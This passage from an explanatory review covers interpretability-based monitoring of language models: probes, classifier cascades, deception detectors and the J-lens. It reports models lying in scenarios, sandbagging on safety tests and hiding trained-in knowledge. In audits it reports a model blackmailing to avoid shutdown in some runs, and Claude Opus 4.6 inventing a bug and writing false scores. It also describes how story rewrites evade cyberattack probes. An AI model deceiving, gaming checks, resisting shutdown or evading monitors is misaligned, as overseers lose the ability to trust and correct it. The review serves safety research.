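The restricted dictionary could still learn a great deal, so "near random" makes the result sound worse than it is. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a perpendicular target, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only 0.02. When the directions were frozen at their starting values, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6.

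Detecting a concept from the single best feature was almost as accurate when the dictionary's directions were random and frozen. At one sparsity setting, accuracy was 0.70, the same as with full training. The encoder could still learn in this control, but freezing the encoder instead lowered accuracy only to 0.65. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, a few will track almost any concept by chance. A feature that separates harmful from harmless requests in a test is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has captured the model's own concept of harm. A monitor doesn't strictly need that concept, but a chance correlation is less likely to hold for new kinds of request.

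Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, and not as proof that dictionaries are useless.

### Concepts that nobody thought to label

A probe can only look for something that somebody has already named and collected examples of. Defenders of dictionaries reply that dictionaries are more useful for suggesting what to look for than for detecting it. The question-mark feature is a small example, since nobody at Google DeepMind had thought to check for question marks.

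Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar case in a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One dictionary feature often conflicted with the labels, and when the researchers read those sentences, many of the labels looked wrong. In a sample, about 25% of the labels differed from the result of a vote among three language models. On sentences with wrong labels, the single feature was considerably more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the original labels. This makes sense because the feature was learned without the labels, so it couldn't reproduce mistakes learned from them.

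Ordinary probes could also reveal many of these problems, however. The researchers found mislabelled sentences by checking where logistic regression disagreed with the labels. In another dataset, human and AI-written texts tended to end with different characters, and the researchers could see this from both a dictionary feature and a probe run over millions of tokens of other text. The dictionary was mostly useful for convenience, since its features came with descriptions. But the descriptions can be wrong too. A feature that identified Italian topics with an AUC of 0.989 was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

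An investigator still has to decide what a probe should detect before training it, and may not know what to look for when reading a worrying conversation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how the company uses dictionaries in this situation. Its researchers find a conversation in which a model behaved badly, look at which features were active, and notice ones for concepts such as distress or the model's awareness that it is being tested. They can then use those features as probes on other conversations.

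The number of active features makes them difficult to monitor. A dictionary with 128 active features per token produces 64,000 activations for a 500-token reply, and many concern only syntax or particular words. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, also argue that dictionaries often find only noisy or very local concepts. They address this by rewarding some features for similar activity on neighbouring tokens.

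Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, train the autoencoder on the residual stream averaged over a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant. Every turn then has about 128 active features, however long it is. Details of individual words tend to cancel out, while the topic and tone remain.

In one example, a small chat model from Alibaba wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. An ordinary dictionary produced features for digits and numerical reasoning, while the turn-averaged one produced a feature for incorrect answers to puzzles about excluded digits. Der and colleagues chose this example for its contrast, but also asked an AI judge to compare the two dictionaries on a larger set of turns. The judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description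 of the turn 77% of the time. When it had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often identify specific words in the text.

These results concern description, so they don't show that a turn-averaged feature would beat a linear probe at detecting harmful requests. They also make it easier to use the two methods together. Researchers can use a dictionary to find a candidate concept, then train a probe on examples of that concept to detect it. This approach would still miss the rare concepts that dictionaries miss.

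### A million exchanges

With either method, most alarms will be false if harmful requests are rare. If 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, a monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Catching the remaining five harmful exchanges would hardly change that ratio.

Developers can remove many of the false alarms by using two monitors in sequence (a cascade). The first monitor uses little compute and checks every exchange. The second uses more compute and checks only the exchanges that the first one flags. If the second monitor also has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, about 90 of the 95 true alarms and 100 of the 10,000 false ones remain. This assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes. If both flag the same harmless chemistry homework, the second removes far fewer false alarms. A cascade also can't recover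 harmful exchanges that the first monitor missed.

A linear probe suits the first stage because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that a probe on all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 dimensions needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

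### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic uses such a cascade to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which used separate language models instead of probes to screen inputs and outputs. These classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

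In the newer system, a linear probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score is high enough, a classifier based on a small Claude model scores the exchange too, and the final score is a weighted average of the two. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This helps in a cascade because the two stages are less likely to make the same mistakes.

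The system ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. Per million exchanges, that is 55,000 sent to the classifier and 500 refusals. If 100 of the million were harmful and the system caught them all, 400 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes. Those mistakes would be a small burden on users, but the flags would be a poor basis for banning people or reporting them to the police.

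Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation and an 87% drop in the refusal rate from the original 0.38%. The probe may account for little of that drop. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design on real traffic, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, and a cascade of two language models without a probe had a rate of 0.036%. The probe most clearly helped by reducing computation, since the final system needed about an eighth as much as that cascade.

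### Google's probes for Gemini

Google's problem was harder in one respect, because requests for help with cyberattacks closely resemble requests for help with ordinary security work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect cyberattack requests, and compared the probes with asking a language model whether a prompt was harmful. The test prompts differed from the training data, and some were close to a million tokens long.

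The next table shows the errors of four monitors. The first probe averages a linear score over all tokens. The second uses the highest value of a running average. The third, which the researchers selected for further tests, processes ten tokens at a time, learns which matter most and uses the highest result.

| | Average over all tokens | Highest running average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
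|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False positives** | | | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 16.8% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
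| Conversations that escalate | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simplest probe missed nearly every attack in very long prompts because averaging over all the tokens diluted the attack's score. If an attack takes up 50 tokens that score +10 each, and the other 899,950 tokens score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Dictionary features averaged over a turn might miss one harmful sentence in a long turn for the same reason.

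Taking the highest running average solves this problem, but it raised false positives to 13.6% because a long harmless prompt has hundreds of thousands of chances to produce a high score. The selected probe did well on both kinds of long prompt, although it was trained only on short ones. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, which would mean 7,000 false alarms per million. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a cascade in which the probe decides the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the rest. They counted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. By that measure, the cascade made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

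Google has since put probes to detect cyberattacks into public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. When another model rewrote requests as stories, with only one attempt at each, the selected probe missed 42.5% of them.

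## Detecting deception from a model's activations

The probes in the previous section detect things in what a user writes. Developers would also like to use activations to detect when the model itself is deceiving someone, because a good lie can't be recognized from the text alone. Linear probes have worked well on the kinds of lies they were designed to detect, but badly on many others.

### Honest and deceptive instructions

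The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B simple statements of fact under two instructions, "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest". They then trained a logistic regression to predict from the activations which instruction the model had received. The method leaves out the last five tokens of each statement, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The probe gets "The blue whale is the..." but not the word that makes the sentence true or false, so it can't learn to recognise false statements and has to rely on whatever the instruction changes inside the model.

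The test scenarios were more realistic. In one, the model acts as a trading bot that receives a tip, trades on it against company policy, and then has to tell its boss whether it had inside information. In others, it deliberately underperforms on a safety test or plays a character with a reason to lie. The AUC was above 0.96 for insider trading and underperformance. With a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary responses, the reported recall was at least 96%.

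That recall figure is probably too high. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) could reproduce it only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the ordinary responses, but the original paper describes using each response's average score. With the threshold set as described, recall on the role-play scenario fell from 96% to 73.2%. The mistake doesn't affect the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

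The probe also made errors that aren't counted in its 1% false positive rate on ordinary responses. According to Natarajan and colleagues, it sometimes flagged completely honest answers as deceptive, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

### What the model believes, says and intends

Deception is a relation between what a model believes, what it says and what it intends the listener to conclude, whereas a question's topic doesn't depend on who asks it. In the earlier lying example, a linear readout could detect a mismatch between belief (A) and assertion (B) only if the layer also contained some combination of the two, such as the conjunction neuron c. Intent adds a third variable, because an actor who knowingly says something false on stage isn't deceiving anyone.

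This also makes it hard to label examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, treat a model as having a belief to the extent that assuming the belief predicts its behaviour, and they show how each part of the relation can go wrong:

- **Intent.** A well-known honesty benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but also described how it snapped to attention, as a novelist might, so it may have treated the prompt as a writing exercise.
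- **Belief.** When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it hard to talk it out of the claim. The prompt may have changed what the model believed.
- **Reflex.** A model that someone has trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

Four cases show what a probe can learn instead of deception. Let F be 1 if the model believes its statement is false, and let R be 1 if it is openly playing a part. Assume that the model intends to mislead whenever it says something it believes is false without openly playing a part, so only F = 1 with R = 0 is deception.

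| What the model does | Deception? | Probe that learned F | Probe that learned R | Probe trained on all four cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a true answer | no | silent | silent | silent |
| Gives an answer it believes is false | yes | alarm | silent | alarm |
| Writes a true line for a character | no | silent | alarm | silent |
| Writes a false line for a character | no | alarm | alarm | silent |

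If the training data contain only the first two cases, a probe can separate them perfectly using F alone, and it will then flag every lying villain in a story. If the "deceptive" examples are all role-play and the honest ones are not, the probe may learn R and miss the second case, the only one that matters. With all four cases in the training data, a readout can use F − R, which is 0, 1, −1 and 0 down the rows, so a threshold of ½ picks out only the second case.

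A probe trained to detect deception can detect tone instead. The standard instructions tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive character, so role-play alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. But the deceptive character may speak differently from the honest one, and the training examples don't separate this difference in style from the intent to deceive.

Natarajan and colleagues found a case where the standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. A prompt told Gemma 2 9B to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. When asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answered truthfully, and only the standard probe flagged the answer. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies did not. The researchers suggest that the standard probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role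 that calls for a lie.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes track falsehood or violated expectations. They told a model to pretend to be dishonest, and labelled true statements as dishonest because they went against what the user expected. On these examples, a perfect falsehood probe would have an AUC near 0, and a perfect probe for violated expectations would have an AUC near 1. Probes trained on other data scored about 0.55, so they did not consistently track either.

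### Which probes work on new kinds of lie

The four cases are a small test of cross-condition generalisation, which is whether a readout works in conditions missing from its training. Deception probes pass some larger versions of this test. Ying and colleagues trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics). A probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German without error, even when the prompts had the same length. However, these models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and were told to lie.

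Ying and colleagues tested the same probes on sycophantic lies. They asked models science questions, then asked again after adding a biography of a user with relevant expertise who preferred a different answer. If a model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of statement detected these lies only slightly better than chance.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested six types of probe on four kinds of lie told by Mistral Small 24B. On kinds of lie they weren't trained on, the probes did worse than guessing, with average AUCs from 0.41 to 0.48. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie averaged 0.93, so the activations did contain the information. The quadratic probe averaged 0.42 on the untrained kinds, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression, even though a quadratic readout can compute "exactly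 one" from pure neurons and so might be expected to help with a relation like lying.

The worst results came from a test set in which the model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.14 at one layer and 0.13 at another, which means it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. This can happen when a cue is correlated with lying in the training data but with honesty in the test data.

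Wording could be such a clue. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) examined the same kind of denial in Llama 3.3 70B. In 125 of its 139 lies, the model denied knowing something, while most of its honest answers claimed knowledge. Checking only whether a reply is a denial gives an AUC of 0.916 without reading any activations. A probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions did slightly better, reaching 0.936 at the middle layer. With a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers, the probe caught none of the 139 lies.

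Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. They tested directions made by subtracting the model's average activation when it played honest characters from its average when it played deceptive ones. The three main directions scored 0.71 to 0.72, within the range of scores for random directions (2.5% of those scored above 0.733).

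A direction for knowledge did better, at 0.79. The researchers built it from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and followed every question with the same scripted denials. Because what the model says stays fixed, the direction detects only one part of the relation, what the model knows. It also worked on Mistral, but only narrowly on Qwen and not on Gemma, which had only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials still answered different questions, so a difference in topic could explain part of the result.

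Cooney and colleagues ran the broadest test, on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When prompts made the models lie, detection worked better on the more capable ones. The researchers also trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One has learned that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

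The standard method's balanced accuracy (the average of its recall and its accuracy on honest answers) fell from a median of 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these trained liars, where 0.5 is chance. Its AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the scores still carried some information about lying, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer separated lies from honest answers. Another probe, which reads the activations when the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the liars' written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

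The next table lists some of these results and three more, two from Natarajan and colleagues and one from Al Zami and colleagues. Most of the probes learned from honest and deceptive instructions.

| Lies in the test | AUC | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies in four other languages | 1.00 | *Rift* |
| Convincing a user of something false, as instructed | 0.98 | Natarajan and colleagues |
| Llama's lies under unfamiliar system prompts | 0.97 | Al Zami and colleagues |
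| Behaviour that training taught the model to hide | 0.75 | Cooney and colleagues |
| Agreeing with an expert user | about 0.55 | Ying and colleagues |
| Lying under pressure in a role | 0.37 | Natarajan and colleagues |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.13–0.14 | Moustafa and colleagues |

The probes do best when a prompt explicitly asks for a lie, the situation closest to their training. Even the original success with insider trading is fragile. A probe that Al Zami and colleagues trained on similar instructions, but at Llama's middle layer, scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies on a newer insider-trading set.

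Label errors may explain some of the failures. In another dataset, which covers dangerous knowledge, researchers count a wrong answer as a lie if the model had earlier answered correctly. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the answer key, and it disagreed with the key for 34% of the supposed lies but only 13% of the honest answers. Label errors can't explain all the failures, though, because probes often score above 0.9 when they are trained and tested on the same kind of lie.

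A high AUC also doesn't guarantee a useful alarm if lies are rare. Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold separately for each dataset so that it flagged 1% of the honest answers. At that threshold, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any of four models.

### One direction or many

These failures could mean that deception has no single direction, and Smith and colleagues argue that it needn't have one. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without containing anything that represents a discovered attack. It finds each one separately by searching for good moves. Similarly, a model's lies might all have the same effect on the listener but be produced by different mechanisms.

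Natarajan and colleagues found that the best probe depends on the kind of deception. They wrote instructions for 16 kinds, such as bluffing, evasion and forgery, and trained a probe on each. Across ten test sets, the standard probe had an average AUC of 0.69, and the best single probe, chosen on separate data, had 0.72. Choosing the best specialised probe for each test set raised the average to 0.80. That figure is too optimistic for real use because they chose the probes after seeing the results. The best probe on one half of a test set was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

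Ying and colleagues also found good evidence for a shared direction. When they trained one probe on all their kinds of truth and deception together, it did about as well on each kind as the best specialised probe. The probe's direction alone gave accuracies from 85% on logic to 100% on insider trading. After removing several such general directions, they still found directions that worked for only one kind. They conclude that both general and specific directions exist.

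A simplified example shows how probes trained on one kind of lie can miss a direction that all lies share. Suppose every lie shifts the activations by a shared vector of length 1 plus a vector of length 3 specific to its kind. All these vectors are perpendicular, and the activations have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. A probe uses the average difference between lies and honest answers as its weights. If it trains on n kinds of lie, the shared part of its weights still has length 1, but averaging shrinks the specific parts to a combined length of 3/√n.

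| Kinds of lie in training | AUC on those kinds | AUC on a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 0.999 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 18 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

A probe trained on one kind of lie relies mostly on the vector specific to that kind, because that vector is longer. Training on several kinds makes the probe slightly worse on familiar lies and much better on new ones. Real probes show a similar improvement. On Llama, probes that Al Zami and colleagues trained on one dataset had an average AUC of 0.73 on the others, while probes trained on all but one dataset averaged 0.85 on the remaining one. This is better evidence for monitoring than the result from Ying and colleagues' joint probe, which was trained on every kind of lie it was tested on.

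A developer could also run many specialised probes together, but their false alarms would add up. If 16 probes each had a 1% false positive rate and made independent errors, at least one would go off in about 15% of harmless cases. Many of the probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained gave similar scores, so the real false alarm rate would probably be lower, but the additional probes would probably also be less useful.

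A shared direction may not persist after further training either. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version, which was trained further to act as an assistant. Training a model against a monitor can also make the monitor less effective.

### Information the model has but may not use

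A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. In their survey, Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on a six-level scale. A working probe supports a claim near the bottom, while a claim near the top requires an intervention, which means changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

Suppose two groups of neurons both encode that a statement is false. One group raises the score of the answer "yes" by 3, and the other lowers it by 3. A probe can detect the information in either group, although it has no net effect on the answer. Weakening the second group by 10% would raise the score by 0.3, which would show that the information reaches the output but its effects normally cancel.

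Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, found effects of this kind in image classifiers and two small language models. The language models had to keep track of relations between pairs of named people; the study did not examine deception. Shu divided a layer's coordinates into four fixed blocks and could read the relation from each block, even when the question took a different form from the one used to find the direction. But the same change to the relation could push the answer in opposite directions. In Qwen2.5, it raised one answer's score relative to the other's by 0.0065 with one presentation of the prompt and lowered it by 0.0018 with another.

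Shu then picked out units that seemed to oppose the effect of such a change and weakened their response by 10% on new inputs. As predicted, the overall effect grew. In an image classifier, weakening one group of units made the background matter more for one choice between two classes and less for another. The effects were tiny, but they show that a unit's role can depend on the decision being made. If the same holds for deception, a probe could correctly detect that a model represents a statement as false without showing whether that representation is leading the model to correct the statement or repeat it.

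Interventions on truth and deception have had similar results. Ying and colleagues added directions to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how strongly it preferred correct answers to wrong ones. Most directions for a specific kind of truth slightly strengthened the preference, while the general direction slightly weakened it. The questions were all factual, which may have favoured the specific directions. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that what works for detecting deception may not work for controlling it.

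Al Zami and colleagues compared two directions that detect lies almost equally well. On Llama's lies under unfamiliar system prompts, a direction derived from role-played characters had an AUC of 0.977, and the standard probe's direction had 0.971. The researchers then added each direction to the model's activations in 27 scenarios where the model had a reason to hide an unfavourable fact. Adding the role-play direction cut the rate at which the model disclosed the fact from 48% to 20%. Adding the probe's direction cut it by only 9 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. The larger effect may not come from a representation of deception, because the role-play direction also made the answers sound like the deceptive characters.

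## Reading a model's unspoken concepts as words

Researchers at Anthropic have built the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words without the labelled examples that a probe needs (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, "spider" appeared high on the list, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the model's answer, "8".

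### From an activation to a list of words

A transformer scores possible next tokens by multiplying the residual stream after the last layer by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The J-lens estimates how an activation in an earlier layer tends to affect those scores.

The researchers start by measuring how a tiny change in each coordinate of the residual stream at one layer changes each coordinate after the last layer. They do this for the same token position and for all later ones. The resulting table of rates of change is a Jacobian matrix. They then average these tables over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

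J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all positions t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the activation at position t in the chosen layer, and h_final(t′) is the activation at position t′ after the last layer. W is the unembedding matrix, and each row of W·J is a direction in the chosen layer that corresponds to one token. To read an activation h, the researchers compute W·norm(J·h), where norm is the rescaling the model applies before unembedding, and sort the tokens by score.

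A two-coordinate layer shows what averaging does. Suppose that raising the first coordinate by 1 raises the score of "spider" by 3 in one context and by 1 in another, while raising the second coordinate by 1 raises the score by 4 in the first context and lowers it by 4 in the second. The average direction for "spider" is (2, 0), so an activation of (1.5, 3) scores 3 before rescaling, and all of that score comes from the first coordinate. Averaging keeps a general tendency to produce the word and removes effects that depend on the context. It would also remove a concept whose effect reverses between contexts, as some did in Shu's experiments, so the lens can miss information that the model uses.

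The later positions matter because a model often retrieves information before using it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" at the name, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word.

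Two older tools work similarly. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate layer. This works in late layers but mostly gives noise in earlier ones. The tuned lens uses a linear map trained to predict the model's output, and it tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps. On six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate step, the J-lens found that step more reliably than either, even when the average covered only ten prompts. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but it isn't meant for that.

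### A direction for each word, but no neuron

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens directions overlap, and weighted sums of them can produce any activation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore limit the number of directions in each sum. They define the J-space as the set of all sums of k J-lens directions with non-negative weights, where k is usually no more than 25.

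Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane show why it matters that at most k directions can be summed. If k is 1, the J-space consists of three rays and leaves out nearly all of the plane. If k is 2, it covers the whole plane, because every point lies between two neighbouring directions. With thousands of dimensions, sums of 25 directions reach only a tiny part of the space, so an activation's closeness to such a sum is informative.

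Each word in this code has its own direction, which combines many coordinates, and each coordinate contributes to many words. The code is therefore mixed at the level of units. An observer of one coordinate would learn almost nothing, but an observer with the whole activation and the matrix W·J can read a list of words.

The J-space part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activations. The readouts are meaningful from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model's layers. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones mostly contain the next token.

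Other parts of the model respond strongly to these directions. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. It amplified the vectors that individual neurons in the previous layer add to the residual stream no more than it amplified random directions.

### Swapping one concept for another

The lists could reflect the model's reasoning without playing any part in it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, likens this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To test it, the researchers measured how much of each of two J-lens directions an activation contained, then swapped the two amounts. If the directions are perpendicular and the activation contains 3 of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap leaves it with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and changes nothing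 else.

After this swap, the model answered "6" instead of "8". In a rhyming couplet, swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. On 50 questions with one unspoken step, when that step was swapped for a random alternative, Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer that matched the alternative in 70% of cases and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 54%.

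Swapping the intermediate step ("spider") took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer ("8"), which suggests that later layers use the step to compute the answer. If the direction for "spider" worked only because it contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same layers. Nanda, who replicated the core claims on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B, found this comparison persuasive, although the two swaps were about equally effective on some of his prompts.

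The researchers also built concept directions without the J-lens, by averaging activations from prompts that involve each concept. They split each direction into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped the two parts separately. In one test, the model named an item it had been told to think of, such as a sport, and in the other it answered questions that involved an unspoken step.

| What the researchers swapped | Named item: new item among the top five outputs | Unspoken step: matching answer came first |
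|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part produced most of the effect, although it made up only 6–7% of the concept's variance in the first test and about 10–15% in the second. Unlike a successful probe, this result is good evidence that the model uses the information.

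The model can also use the same direction to answer different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout. The model may represent small numbers along directions that don't match their tokens. If so, a monitor could miss them too.

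### What the model can do without its J-space

Some tasks don't depend on the J-space even when the relevant word is in it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks, so a word can appear in a readout without affecting what the model is doing at that moment.

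In other cases, the model used information missing from the list. It broke lines of text at about the right width, which requires keeping track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the readouts. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions in one passage, and swapping them changed its answer.

The researchers then suppressed most of the J-space's content by removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for tokens the model was likely to output next, so that the removal wouldn't prevent it from stating its answer. With the widest band, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell to nearly zero. The quality of summaries, translations and sonnets fell below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers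 in a passage barely changed.

Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps. A model that writes out its reasoning depends less on the J-space, and a monitor can read much of that reasoning in the text. The lens is most useful when the model has to combine facts without writing anything down. A harmful action that requires no such reasoning could leave little trace in either the J-space or the text.

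### Comparison with a workspace in the brain

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues relate their results to global workspace theory, which describes the brain as many specialised processors that mostly work separately and unconsciously. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all the processors can read. The researchers use the theory to describe what the J-space does and take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

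Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory's neural version, call the finding a landmark. But they also point out that the J-space has no dedicated units, since its directions run through the same units that carry everything else. Their theory predicts that the brain has a particular type of workspace neuron, with long connections and a higher density in areas such as the prefrontal cortex. They think the brain's physical constraints probably favoured such cells, though they cite recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex that hint at overlapping directions there too. Even if dedicated workspace neurons exist, each could still help represent more than one concept.

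In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. The Anthropic researchers then blended the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions smoothly. From about layer 38, it was usually close to the activation for one country or the other, even when the two were blended equally. This makes a readout easier to interpret, but the list can hide ambiguity in the input.

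Dehaene and Naccache also thought the capacity seemed high, because about 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once, while human working memory holds three or four items. Many of those directions belong to the same idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When all 80 words came from one category, nearly all of them were present once the model had read the first few, including those it hadn't read yet.

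This spread to related words can give a monitor false alarms. After reading only "shark", the model had "whale" and "submarine" on its list. The Jennifer Aniston concept cell that also fired to Lisa Kudrow poses a similar problem, but with the model's list, an observer can at least see the other words and judge what they have in common.

### Signs of manipulation and of recognising a test

In one safety audit, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and read that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down that day. As the model read the emails about the affair, the words read from its internal state included "leverage" and "black", the first token of "blackmail". At the shutdown notice, they included "threat" and "survival", and just before the model's turn to write, they included "threatening" and "murder".

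Yet the unaltered model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs over six versions of this scenario. An alarm that treated those words as a sign of imminent blackmail would have been wrong every time. The words may reflect a strategy the model was considering, or they may just describe the situation, as they might for a human reading the same emails.

The list also contained "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed about 30 directions for words of this kind and ran the scenarios again. The share of runs where the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). They compared these results only with the unaltered model, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the activations in general, but the result suggests that recognising the test had contributed to the good behaviour. In most runs the model still refused,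 often on ethical grounds.

Audits of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release produced similar examples. In one, the model failed to find a bug and decided to invent one. "Panic" appeared as it changed course, and "fake" appeared before it had written any word about deception. In another, it edited a file of scores instead of improving the system the scores measured, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values. Researchers picked out individual transcripts and read them by hand, so these examples show what the lens can find, but not how often "fake" or "manipulation" would appear during honest work.

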